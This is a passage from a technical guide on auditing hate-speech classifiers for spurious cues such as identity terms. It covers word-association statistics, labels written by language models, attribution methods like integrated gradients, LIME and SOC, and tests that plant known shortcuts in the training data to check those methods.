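An audit may not need so strict a threshold. Bonferroni protects against false discoveries, but people will read the list anyway and can dismiss a false candidate in a few minutes, whereas a missed one stays in the classifier. The name of a small religious community, for example, may occur in five texts and could never pass. A reasonable compromise is to apply the strict threshold to the general vocabulary and to check a fixed list of identity terms whatever their z.

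### Phrases, small words and features that are not words

Counting single words splits up phrases. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) examined the 25,000 tweets that Davidson and colleagues released, excluding all words in a hate-speech lexicon. Among the remaining tokens, PMI and the z-statistic both ranked "trash" highly, along with "is", "the" and the full stop. A separate analysis of the classifier's mistakes found "white" next to "trash", so the real cue may well be the phrase "white trash". Counting pairs and triples of words would show this directly.

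The paper aims to explain why classifiers give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American English. If speakers of that dialect use some of the lexicon words in a friendly way, leaving those words out of the search excludes part of the likely explanation.

Many analysts also delete very common words such as "the" and "you". *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), which compares how clinicians and language models justify psychiatric diagnoses, tried several settings and got the most informative results from single words with the common ones removed. Monroe and colleagues advise against deleting them, because a standard list would remove "her" from a debate about abortion. The same objection applies to hate speech, where "they", "them" and "these" often mark the group under attack. It is safer to keep such words in the count and use a statistic that accounts for their frequency.

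The same formulas work for anything that can be counted. In *DATALAB*, Xiao, Fu and colleagues (2022) computed PMI between labels and text length, and found that in one well-known dataset of sentence pairs, short sentences tended to have one label and long ones another. Seed labels should also correlate with length, because a longer post has more chances to contain a seed. Hashtags, links, authors and posting dates are worth checking in the same way.

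### Sorting the list by hand

Slurs and group names both get high scores, so the statistics can't separate them. Gardner and colleagues take the strict view that no single word in a language task should carry information about the label, so every association that passes the test is an artefact. That seems right for "people" and "mosque" but is harder to accept for a slur.

Ramponi and Tonelli took four collections of human-labelled posts, from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, all gathered without keyword searches. They computed PMI for each word or word fragment, averaged the scores across the four platforms and kept the top 200. Two coders with a background in linguistics then decided whether each one could convey hate and whether it referred to a minority identity, with five randomly chosen posts as examples of its use. Their answers sort the words and fragments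 into four groups.

| | Refers to an identity | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic: may convey hate | slurs, including reclaimed ones | "hate", "kill", "disgusting", "racist" |
| Spurious: should not predict hate | "jews", "women", "muslim", "gay" | "people", "country", "illegal", "kids" |

The coders' agreement on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.69 before they discussed their differences and 0.83 afterwards. The lower figure is the better guide to how reliable the sorting is, because another pair of coders would start without that discussion. Some disagreements were slips, but others were real differences about what a word means. Ramponi and Tonelli published the disputed cases with both answers, and an auditor should do the same.

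Averaging across platforms demoted words such as "RT", which marks a retweet and was prominent only on Twitter, but it did not demote identity terms. Five of the top ten words after averaging were "white", "black", "jews", "women" and "jew". A word that predicts hate on every platform is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one collection, but it can still be a bad indicator. Seed terms cannot fully explain these associations, because people labelled the posts and no keyword search selected them.

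The four groups are too coarse for a word like "racist". Ramponi and Tonelli list it among the authentic indicators, but Gao's thesis on the election tweets gives it as a word people use to criticise hate. Either can be right, depending on the posts. A separate group for words about hate would make coders look at how people use each one. It would also help to split the spurious words that don't refer to an identity into topic words and traces of data collection.

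Five posts are enough to recognise a word's main meaning but not a mixture of meanings. If 30% of a word's uses are hateful, five random posts will include no hateful one about 17% of the time. With twenty posts, the risk is below 0.1%. The auditor should draw some posts from the texts labelled hateful and some from the rest, since a word can mean different things in the two groups. Coders should not see the labels while they read.

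Ramponi and Tonelli counted the fragments into which BERT splits unfamiliar words, so their list includes plural endings such as "s" and "es". Counting what the model receives is useful for later repairs, but whole words are easier to sort. The coders found fragments among the hardest items to judge.

### Slur lexicons as a reference

A slur lexicon can speed up the sorting and help catch words the coders don't know. The most useful kind gives all the meanings of a word. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built one from Wiktionary. It has 3,904 English entries, each listing the word's offensive and inoffensive meanings and the identity it targets. A language model did much of the filtering and wrote the descriptions. Two legal experts reviewed a tenth of the English entries. They were satisfied with more than 90% of those, and their corrections to the rest were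 mostly minor.

A lexicon match shows that a word can be a slur, but only the sampled posts can show whether it is usually used as one in these data. A missing entry is even weaker evidence, since the databases in the election study lacked 86 words that the team judged to be strong slurs.

A lexicon is most likely to lack words whose derogatory sense is new, so the auditor should note when it was compiled and when the posts were written. To address this problem, Franzese and colleagues built a 19-word lexicon by comparing American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024. "Shill", for example, occurs 338 times in the newspapers and 1,115 times in the posts, while "swine" falls from 37,265 to 237. Counts alone don't show a change of meaning, so they also read up to ten occurrences of each candidate from each period, and removed "troll", "simp", "stan" and "yahoo".

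The lexicon doesn't show exactly when a word became derogatory, because there is a gap of more than 35 years between its two archives and Wiktionary's dated quotations were too sparse to fill it. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory, which Franzese and colleagues attribute to the polite language of old newspapers, so the list gives no information about slurs that their targets have since reclaimed. For an audit, it is more direct to compute a word's PMI separately for each year of the training data. A jump in one year could come from a new insult or a news event, and a few posts from that year will usually show which.

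Using a language model to sort the words is risky because its choices can vary between runs. Franzese and colleagues ran two Gemini 3 models ten times each to pick out words whose derogatory sense had changed over time. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words on average, and runs of different models shared about 5%. Judging whether a word is a slur today is probably easier, but an auditor who uses a model for this should repeat the run and have people check the result.

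### When a language model wrote the labels

A language model's labelling rule is unwritten, but the counting works as before, since it needs only texts and labels.

The usual performance scores cannot replace this inspection. In the experiments by Shubeli and colleagues, BERT's mean AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647 with its own labels but rose to 0.861 with Llama 3's. With its own labels, the score fell on three of the six dataset pairs and rose on one; on the other two, BERT labelled no post confidently enough for it to be added. The gain from Llama's labels appears on all six pairs and is clearly real, but these figures do not show which cues BERT learned from Llama. A BERT that had learned to raise the score of every post mentioning Muslims could also reach 0.861 if few harmless test posts mentioned them.

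A classifier can reach a high AUC even when many of its training labels are wrong. Shubeli and colleagues checked Llama's confident labels against human ones and found 7.3% wrong on Davidson's tweets, 24.2% on HatEval and 35.2% on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. On HateXplain, 99% of the errors were harmless posts labelled hateful. If about 41% of the confidently labelled posts are hateful, as in the test set, Llama labelled nearly six in ten of the harmless ones hateful. BERT trained on these labels still reached an AUC of about 0.85. Some of the errors are debatable, because Shubeli and colleagues counted a post as not hateful when its annotators reached no majority. They don't report whether the errors cluster on posts that name particular groups.

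An auditor can find out by having people label a sample of the same texts without seeing the model's labels, and then comparing each word's associations under the two sets. Here is an invented result for 1,000 posts about religion:

| Posts | Number | Hateful according to people | Hateful according to the model | Harmless posts the model called hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "Muslim" | 100 | 25 | 55 | 32 of 75 (43%) |
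| Without "Muslim" | 900 | 175 | 235 | 80 of 725 (11%) |

The model labels 290 posts hateful, compared with 200 under the human labels. PMI allows for this by dividing by each labeller's base rate, but the PMI for "Muslim" is still higher under the model's labels, at 0.92 bits compared with 0.32 under the human labels. The last column, which is easier to interpret, shows that the model wrongly flags harmless posts four times as often when they contain the word. Someone should read those 32 posts, because harmless posts about Muslims may quote abuse more often than other posts do, and the quotations could be misleading the model rather than the word itself.

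Shubeli and colleagues found that Llama's labels were wrong on 39.7% of the posts where it disagreed with BERT, compared with 25.5% of random posts. Sampling such posts is therefore a good way to find labels to correct in the training data, but it would exaggerate the error rates in the table. A purely random sample contains few hateful texts when hate is rare. More than 97% of the web texts that Dang and colleagues labelled came out as neutral, so 1,000 random texts would include fewer than 30 labelled hateful. Drawing one random sample of texts with the word and another of texts without it avoids both problems.

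The comparison can reveal only the associations that the model added. It will not show a bias that the annotators share with the model, and the identity terms in Ramponi and Tonelli's top ten suggest that people have such associations too. Asking more language models can't replace asking people, because, as Dang and colleagues point out, giving each model an equal vote amplifies the biases the models share.

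A classifier does not always fully learn the wrong associations in its labels. Shubeli and colleagues also tried a much weaker labeller, OLMo-1B, whose confident labels were wrong 41% of the time. OLMo-1B's own mean AUC was 0.654, but BERT reached 0.766 after training on its labels. BERT had already been trained on human labels from another dataset, which may have kept it from learning some of the errors. The auditor can't tell from the labels which errors BERT learned, so they have to examine the trained model.

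## Scoring the words and phrases the trained classifier uses

An auditor can find out which associations a classifier has learned by giving each word in a text an attribution score, which estimates how much the word contributed to the prediction. Combining these scores over many texts produces a ranked list of the classifier's indicators, which people can then sort as they would the list from the labels.

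### The weights of a word-count model

The easiest classifier to inspect is a logistic regression on word counts, or "bag-of-words" model, which ignores word order. It computes

s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where x₁ is the number of times the first word in the vocabulary occurs in the text, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. The score s is the logarithm of the odds that the text is hateful, so a score of 0 means a probability of one half. A word with a weight of 1.4 multiplies the odds by about four each time it occurs. Sorting the vocabulary by weight gives an exact list of what this model relies on.

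Weights can differ from counts because training takes the other words into account. If a slur already predicts the labels, a word that sometimes occurs beside it may get little weight. But in the six invented posts, where the slur and "Muslim" always occur together, the usual penalty on large weights splits the weight equally between them.

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained a model of this kind on 24,353 human-labelled posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. From the words with the highest weights, they picked 25 identity words, including "muslim", "jews", "black", "women", "transgender" and "religion".

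That list describes only the word-count model. A BERT classifier trained on the same posts may have learned different indicators. It has no single weight per word, because a word's effect depends on the rest of the text.

### Gradients

BERT represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The gradient gives the rate at which the hate score changes when each of those numbers changes slightly. If xᵢ is the vector of word i and gᵢ is the gradient for that vector, two simple attribution scores are

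gradient norm = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + …)

gradient times input = gᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + gᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + ….

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the hate score is to the word. It is never negative, so it does not distinguish words that raise the score from words that lower it. Gradient times input can be positive or negative. It estimates how far the hate score would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero, assuming the score changes at a constant rate.

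That assumption often fails. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores are zero, even though the input is the whole reason the output is 1. A post with several slurs can have the same problem, since a small change to any one of them makes little difference.

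Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input x:

integrated gradient = (x − x′) × average gradient between x′ and x.

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. For a word, the auditor repeats this calculation for every number in the word's vector and adds the results.

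Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero baseline for text and find that 20 to 300 points along the path are usually enough. The calculation can be checked, because the words' scores should add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the text and for the baseline. In a classifier that sorts questions by type, the method showed that the name "charles" had become a cue for yes-or-no questions.

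The method's weak point is its baseline. No real post consists of zero vectors, and a different baseline would give different scores. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. They prove uniqueness under different sets of assumptions.

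### Removing words

Other methods change the text and record the new score. They need no access to the inside of the model. The simplest is occlusion, which blanks out a word or phrase p:

occlusion score = s(x) − s(x with p blanked out).

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes random sets of words from the text many times over. It then fits a small linear model g to the classifier's scores f for the altered texts z by minimising

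the sum over z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original. The coefficients of g are the word scores. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. It turned out to rely on words like "Posting", which comes from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Counting would have found that association too, but LIME showed that the classifier was using it.

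Shapley values come from game theory. Suppose the auditor blanks out a text and then restores its words one at a time. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is restored, taken over all possible orders. SHAP, a popular method, builds on this idea. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that some of the partly blank inputs will be very unlike the training data, which may distort the scores.

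Here are invented scores for one of the earlier posts, "Muslim SLURs ruin this town":

| Version of the post | Score (log-odds) | Probability of hate |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim SLURs ruin this town | 4.0 | 0.98 |
| [blank] SLURs ruin this town | 3.6 | 0.97 |
| Muslim [blank] ruin this town | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| [blank] [blank] ruin this town | −1.6 | 0.17 |

Occlusion gives the slur a score of 4.0 − 1.8 = 2.2 and "Muslim" a score of 4.0 − 3.6 = 0.4, which understates how much the group name can matter. When the slur is absent, the name raises the probability of hate from 0.17 to 0.86. Its occlusion score is low only because the probability is already high when the slur is present.

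Shapley values give the name a fairer score. If the other three words stay in place, the name and the slur can be added in two orders. "Muslim" adds 3.4 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, for an average of 1.9. The slur adds 5.2 when it comes first and 2.2 when it comes second, for an average of 3.7. The two averages sum to 5.6, the difference between the top and bottom rows.

Auditors should work with log-odds because, in this example, removing "Muslim" from the full post changes the predicted probability by less than 0.01.

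### Sampling and occlusion

Sampling and occlusion, or SOC, deals with the same problem by replacing the neighbouring words. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. It has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a word or phrase and the number of neighbouring words to replace.
2. A language model fills those positions with plausible new words, given the phrase and the rest of the text. It does this many times.
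3. The classifier scores each new text twice, once with the phrase in place and once with the phrase blanked out.
4. The SOC score is the average difference between the two.

As a formula, with K sampled sets of neighbours,

SOC score = (1 ÷ K) × the sum over samples of [s(text with new neighbours) − s(same text with p blanked out)].

To score "Muslim" in the post above, suppose the window covers one word on each side. Only the slur is next to it, so only the slur changes. Four invented samples might give:

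| Word drawn to follow "Muslim" | Score with "Muslim" | Score with "Muslim" blanked out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| families | 1.9 | −1.4 | 3.3 |
| voters | 1.6 | −1.5 | 3.1 |
| shops | 1.1 | −1.7 | 2.8 |
| SLURs | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |

The SOC score is 2.4, six times the occlusion score. It would be higher without the last row, where the language model put the slur back. Jin and colleagues trained their language model on the classifier's training texts. If a seed rule labelled those texts, slurs may often follow group names in them, so the language model may tend to put slurs back. An auditor could also try a language model trained on ordinary text and compare the results.

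The main evidence for SOC comes from film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of each phrase. For a BERT classifier, SOC's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings, compared with 0.41 for occlusion. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because an attribution score should describe the classifier, and a badly trained classifier may disagree with people.

Occlusion estimates a word's effect on the classification of one particular post, which is what a user whose post was removed would want to know. SOC estimates the word's effect across many plausible contexts, which suits a general list of indicators. SOC can still miss an effect if a slur outside the window has already determined the classification.

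The methods differ greatly in cost. These are approximate numbers of model runs for one 20-word text:

| Method | Gives a direction | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | no | 1 |
| Gradient times input | yes | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | yes | 20–300 |
| Occlusion, every word | yes | 21 |
| SOC, every word, 20 samples | yes | 800 |
| LIME | yes | 100–15,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | yes | about 1 million |

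In practice, software estimates Shapley values from a sample of the possible versions.

### Attention weights, and methods that disagree

With every prediction, BERT also computes attention weights, which control how much information flows from each word's position to the others. These weights are flawed as attribution scores. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a word raised or lowered the hate score. They also don't account for the other routes information takes through the network. After several layers, the vector at the position of "Muslim" contains information from the whole sentence, so a high weight there may have little to do with the word itself.

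*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) measured how often attribution methods get the direction of an effect wrong. On transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, raw attention had a violation score of 0.454, barely better than the 0.468 for random scores, though it did beat random scores on the paper's other measures. Gradient times input was worse than both on direction, at 0.501, so a signed score may still have the wrong sign.

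*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) is more favourable to attention. In its tests, which included hate speech, explanations based on attention could compete with other leading methods. However, its method uses a separate measure of faithfulness to choose among several ways of combining the attention weights for each prediction, so the results support checking explanations more than they support reading raw weights.

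Established methods can contradict each other too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a film review. The gradient norm scores the word "eastwood" highest of any word in the review, gradient times input and LIME both score it lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling score. All four methods explain the same prediction by the same BERT model. An auditor checking whether the classifier relies on actors' names could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method.

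No scoring method is settled as the best. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) still compares gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, along with two variants. *ferret* (2022), a software tool demonstrated on sentiment and hate speech, runs several methods and measures how well each matches the model's behaviour. It makes sense to use at least two methods that work differently, such as SOC and integrated gradients, and to look closely at the words they disagree on. Planting a known cue in the training data is a stronger test of a method.

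### From scores for each text to one list

A word's score differs from text to text, so the auditor has to combine the scores. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) explain that adding them up favours very common words, because small random errors accumulate, while averaging them favours words that occur only once.

An invented example shows both problems. Assume that the scores of each word vary between texts with a standard deviation of 1.

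| Word | Occurrences | Mean score | Total | Mean minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.00 |
| mosque | 60 | 1.50 | 90 | 1.24 |
| vermine | 1 | 3.00 | 3 | cannot be estimated |

Ranking by the total puts "the" first, and ranking by the mean puts "vermine" first. Requiring at least ten occurrences removes "vermine", and ranking by the last column then favours words whose average is both high and reliable. As with the counts, rare identity terms need a separate check.

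LIME combines a word's scores by adding up their absolute values and taking the square root. This reduces the advantage of common words but discards the direction, so a word that strongly lowers the hate score ranks as high as one that strongly raises it. For hate speech, it is better to list words that raise the score separately from words that lower it. The words that lower it are also worth reading, because someone could add them to a hateful post to get it past the filter.

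BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so the auditor needs a way to score each whole word. With occlusion or SOC, the auditor should blank out all the pieces of a word together. With gradient times input or integrated gradients, the auditor can add the scores of the pieces.

The most useful extra list covers only false positives, the harmless posts that the classifier flagged. Slurs dominate a list based on all flagged posts, so identity terms may be easier to see in this one. People need to label a sample of the flagged posts first, because automatic labels can't identify the false positives. The seed rule would count a flag on the post about the insulted neighbour as correct.

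A ranked list also doesn't show how much a word's score varies between texts. A word with a mean score of 1 might score about 1 everywhere, or 4 in a quarter of its texts and 0 in the rest. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) address this in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* by grouping texts with similar patterns of scores, so a developer can look for patterns across a whole dataset without reading the highlighted texts one at a time.

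### What Kennedy and colleagues found in BERT

Kennedy and colleagues also trained BERT on the Gab posts. They computed SOC scores on 1,586 test posts, with 20 samples and a window of 20 words, and averaged them for each word. The 20 words with the highest averages fall into roughly three groups:

| Kind of word | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs | 9 | slurs for Black, Jewish, gay and Japanese people |
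| Groups, religions and related words | 7 | "mosques", "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "muhammad", "mexican", "muslim" |
| Other | 4 | "nuke", "nihon", "niro", "nitrous" |

The grouping is approximate, because two of the nine slurs also have ordinary or dated uses. But BERT had clearly learned to treat several group names as strong evidence of hate, even though it was trained on human labels. "Mosques" ranked fourth, above most of the slurs.

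Only five of the word-count model's 25 identity words appear in BERT's top 20, and "mosques" and "muhammad" are not among the 25. An auditor who checked only the simpler model's identity terms would have missed one of BERT's strongest indicators. The comparison isn't exact, since one list comes from weights and the other from SOC, but it is a good reason to inspect the model that will be used.

"Nuke" makes sense because the hateful label in this dataset includes calls for violence. "Nihon" (a Japanese name for Japan), "niro" and "nitrous" are harder to explain. They all begin with the same two letters as the n-word, and BERT's tokenizer may split them into pieces that include one it also uses for that slur. This is an inference, as Kennedy and colleagues do not discuss these words, but running them through the tokenizer would test it in a minute. The paper mentions no minimum count, so each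 word may instead have occurred only once or twice and got a high average by chance.

It is also unclear how stable the list is. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, retrained the classifier on the same data and got an average F1 of 60, compared with 68 in the original. They reprint the original top 20, so their report does not show whether their own models learned the same words. An auditor can check stability with little effort by training the classifier several times with different random starting points and keeping the words that rank high every time.

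### Phrases

Some cues exist only as combinations of words. Jin and colleagues give the example of "not interesting" in a negative film review. Removing "interesting" makes the review less negative, so occlusion scores it as a negative word. That score is accurate for the sentence but would mislead readers in a general list of negative words.

SOC can score a whole phrase by blanking it out as a unit. The auditor can then compare the phrase with its parts:

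extra effect = score of the phrase − sum of the scores of its words.

Suppose "white" scores 0.4 on its own, "trash" scores 0.9 and "white trash" scores 3.1. The extra effect of combining the words is 1.8, more than half of the phrase's score. Shapley values for single words cannot show this, because they divide the joint effect between the two words.

Jin and colleagues start with single words and repeatedly merge neighbouring phrases, which avoids scoring every possible phrase. In a classifier that detects relationships between people, this method showed that "a sister" followed by a person's name was a cue for siblings. In an audit of a hate-speech classifier, phrases to look for include "go back to" and "these people", whose individual words would rank low.

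### Tracing a prediction to its training texts

Word scores show what the classifier relies on but not where it learned to do so. Training-example attribution looks for the training texts that most affected a prediction. The best-known technique is the influence function,

influence of training text i on test text t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i),

where L is the model's error on a text, ∇L is the gradient of that error with respect to the model's parameters, and H is a matrix of second derivatives. The result estimates how the error on t would change if text i counted slightly more in training. With the classifier's own prediction as the label for t, a negative value means that text i supported the prediction.

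For BERT, the matrix H is too large to store, so researchers use approximations. A much simpler alternative is to find the training texts whose internal vectors are closest to that of the test text. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) compared these approaches in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. Computing influence functions for BERT's top five layers took about five minutes per test text, or six days for a test set of 1,821. Computing similarity took about 0.2 seconds for the whole set.

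They also removed the 500 training texts that each method ranked highest, retrained BERT and measured how far the probability of its original prediction fell. On film reviews, the average fall was 0.54 with similarity, 0.53 with an influence function limited to the last layer, and 0.02 with random texts. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the influence function did better than similarity, with a fall of 0.41 compared with 0.27. Similarity is therefore a reasonable first choice, although a similar text may not have influenced the prediction.

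For a weakly supervised classifier, this search can lead back to the labelling rule. Suppose the classifier flags "Muslim family buys its first home", and eight of the ten closest hateful-labelled training texts got their labels from the seed "islamist". That seed is then the most likely cause. If the classifier itself labelled eight of the ten in round 3, the problem more likely lies in the bootstrapping. The auditor should compare these numbers with the whole training set, because a seed that produced 80% of all the hateful labels would account for about eight in ten of almost any selection of hateful-labelled texts. Neither this paper nor the next one tested the idea on weakly supervised data, but it is a plausible extension of their results.

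*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* scores the words inside influential training texts. For each test text, it takes the most and least influential training texts, finds the highest-scoring word in each, and counts how often each word comes up. This can reveal a cue that the test text does not contain.

To study dialect bias in Davidson's tweets, the paper trained BERT on 5,000 of them and examined the model's mistakes, again ignoring the lexicon words. The influential tweets alone showed no clear pattern. Integrated gradients on the misclassified tweets ranked the full stop, "you", "@" and "the" near the top. The combined method gave "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

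To check these words, the paper masked each one in the tweets that contained it and counted how often the prediction changed:

| Masked token | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3% |
| "you" | 13.6% |
| "the" | 12.7% |
| "@" | 10.5% |
| "!" | 7.6% |
| "trash" | 5.0% |
| A random token | 1.8% |

The classifier clearly depends on some words and symbols that have little to do with toxicity. The evidence that it uses "white trash" as a single cue is weaker, because masking "white" changed far more predictions than masking "trash". However, the two figures come from different sets of tweets and the table gives no counts, so masking the whole phrase would be a better test.

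The experiment found real shortcuts, but it did not explain the dialect bias, because none of the listed tokens is distinctive of African-American English. The method may also have been weaker than necessary. Bastings and colleagues criticise the paper for averaging the components of the gradient, an approach that did badly in their own tests of BERT.

A small user study in the same paper suggests the combination helps people. Nine graduate students tried to identify misleading words the researchers had inserted into film reviews. They were right 47% of the time with the combined method, 32% with word scores alone and 4% with influential texts alone. Finding a cue by reading whole training texts is slow, so an auditor should look at the labelling record and the word scores together.

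### Implicit hate

A ranked list is least informative about hate expressed without hateful words. Kennedy and colleagues cite a Gab post that mentions the criticism of Donald Trump for calling Haiti, El Salvador and Africa "shitholes", then adds that he "was simply speaking the truth". The post expresses contempt by endorsing, in its second sentence, the remark reported in the first.

If the classifier misses this post, the list will contain no indicators for it, because no word raised the score enough. If the classifier flags it, "shitholes" and "Africa" will probably get high scores. They might get the same scores in a post that ends by calling the remark disgraceful, so the list cannot show whether the classifier connected the two sentences.

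SOC could give "speaking the truth" an average score close to zero even if the phrase was decisive in this post, because SOC replaces the surrounding words and the phrase is harmless in most contexts. Ordinary occlusion would do better, but blanking out the phrase leaves an unfinished sentence, which may itself change the score. It is more informative to replace "speaking the truth" with "talking nonsense" and see whether the hate score falls.

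## Checking whether a scoring method can find a known shortcut

For the same prediction, one scoring method can rank a word first and another can rank it last, as happened with "eastwood", so an auditor needs to know which ranking to believe. Researchers call a ranking faithful if it reflects what the model uses. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a trained classifier relies on.

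One way to test scoring methods is to give a classifier a shortcut on purpose and see which ones find it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of scoring methods, notes that this provides a controlled ground truth, which human annotations alone cannot.

### The protocol

Bastings and colleagues set out the procedure in six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut. The simplest uses two made-up tokens, one that always goes with the label "toxic" and one that always goes with "not toxic".
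2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and set the label to match the token, whatever the text says. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another of the same type on the original.
4. Test both on new texts with planted tokens. The first should get nearly 100% right. The second should get about 50%, because nothing else in these texts predicts the label.
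5. Use the scoring method to rank the words in each planted text by their contribution to the first classifier's prediction.
6. Check how high the planted tokens rank.

Step 4 makes the test convincing. The classifiers trained on planted data scored at least 99.7% on every planted test set, while the others scored 50%, so the first group must have used the tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, which means they had also learned the real task.

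### Three kinds of planted cue

The single token determines the output, just as a group name like "Muslim" would in a badly trained hate-speech classifier that flagged every post containing it.

The second cue, a token in context, determines the label only if another special token is also present. A classifier might use "vermin" this way, flagging it in a post that also names an ethnic group but not in an advert for pest control.

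The third is an ordered pair, where reversing the order of two tokens flips the label. "Immigrants attack locals" and "locals attack immigrants" differ only in word order, which determines who attacks whom.

For the two-token cues, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels. Otherwise the classifier could have learned that any text with a special token contained a planted cue.

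### Precision at k and mean rank

If a cue has k tokens, precision at k is the share of them that appear among the top k words of the ranking, averaged over texts:

precision at k = average of (planted tokens in the top k ÷ k).

Mean rank is the average position of the lowest-ranked planted token. It shows how far down the list an auditor would have to read to find the whole cue. The best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

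Suppose a method ranks the two planted tokens first and second in one text, first and fortieth in another, and second and sixth in a third. The precisions are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.67. The mean rank of the lower-placed token is (2 + 40 + 6) ÷ 3 = 16. Unlike the precision, the mean rank shows that one token was sometimes far down the list.

### Results on toxic comments

One of the three datasets consists of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic, which makes it the closest to hate speech. These are the precision figures for BERT and for an LSTM, the older type of network used in the 2016 election system:

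| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

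For BERT, the gradient norm is clearly the best of the four methods, and also the simplest. For the LSTM, it is the worst on all three cues, and integrated gradients does best overall. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. An auditor who chose a method because it worked on BERT could get a poor list from the election system's LSTM.

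LIME's results show why a single-token test is not enough. In BERT, LIME found all the shortcut tokens when the shortcut was a single token, but only 59% of the tokens in the context cue, where its mean rank was 77. It typically ranked one of the cue's two tokens near the top and the other far down. In the pest-control example, an auditor might see "vermin" on the list but not learn that the classifier reacts to it only beside a group name.

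Even when the gradient norm scores perfectly on ordered pairs by ranking both tokens at the top, the ranking does not show that their order matters. The auditor would have to swap the words to find out.

A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of taking the norm, cuts precision on these comments from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.46. With integrated gradients, replacing the zero baseline with BERT's mask token raises precision on single tokens from 0.41 to 0.70 if the calculation uses log-odds, but precision falls to 0.28 if it uses probabilities. If a report names integrated gradients but omits these settings, readers can't judge the list.

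These numbers come from one training run per classifier, so small differences mean little. The experiment also left out SOC, which produced the Gab study's list of BERT's hate indicators. SOC may well do better than LIME on words in context, since it varies the neighbouring words, but an auditor should run the test on it before using it. For BERT, it makes sense to find candidates with the gradient norm and then, because the norm gives no direction, use a signed method or edit the text to see whether each one raises or lowers the hate score.

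### Tests on newer models

A cue that determines the label in a sixth of the training texts is much stronger than most real ones. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested weaker cues by inserting one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, then training GPT-2 to classify the reviews. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, accuracy fell by an average of 33 percentage points on test reviews containing the name associated with the opposite label. At 1%, the model misclassified every such review. A name that appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched its label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

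This is bad news for weak supervision, because a group name can easily be that common and that consistent among seed-labelled posts.

Eshuijs and colleagues then tested whether scoring methods gave the shortcut name higher scores than a random name in the same review. LIME and their own method both did this better than integrated gradients. Their method traces the output of certain attention heads (components that move information between words) back to individual words, and it needs one model run per text, compared with 3,000 for LIME. They did not test the gradient norm, which did best on BERT, so its performance on GPT-2 is unconfirmed. They warn that their method could point to a final full stop if the model has gathered information from the whole sentence there.

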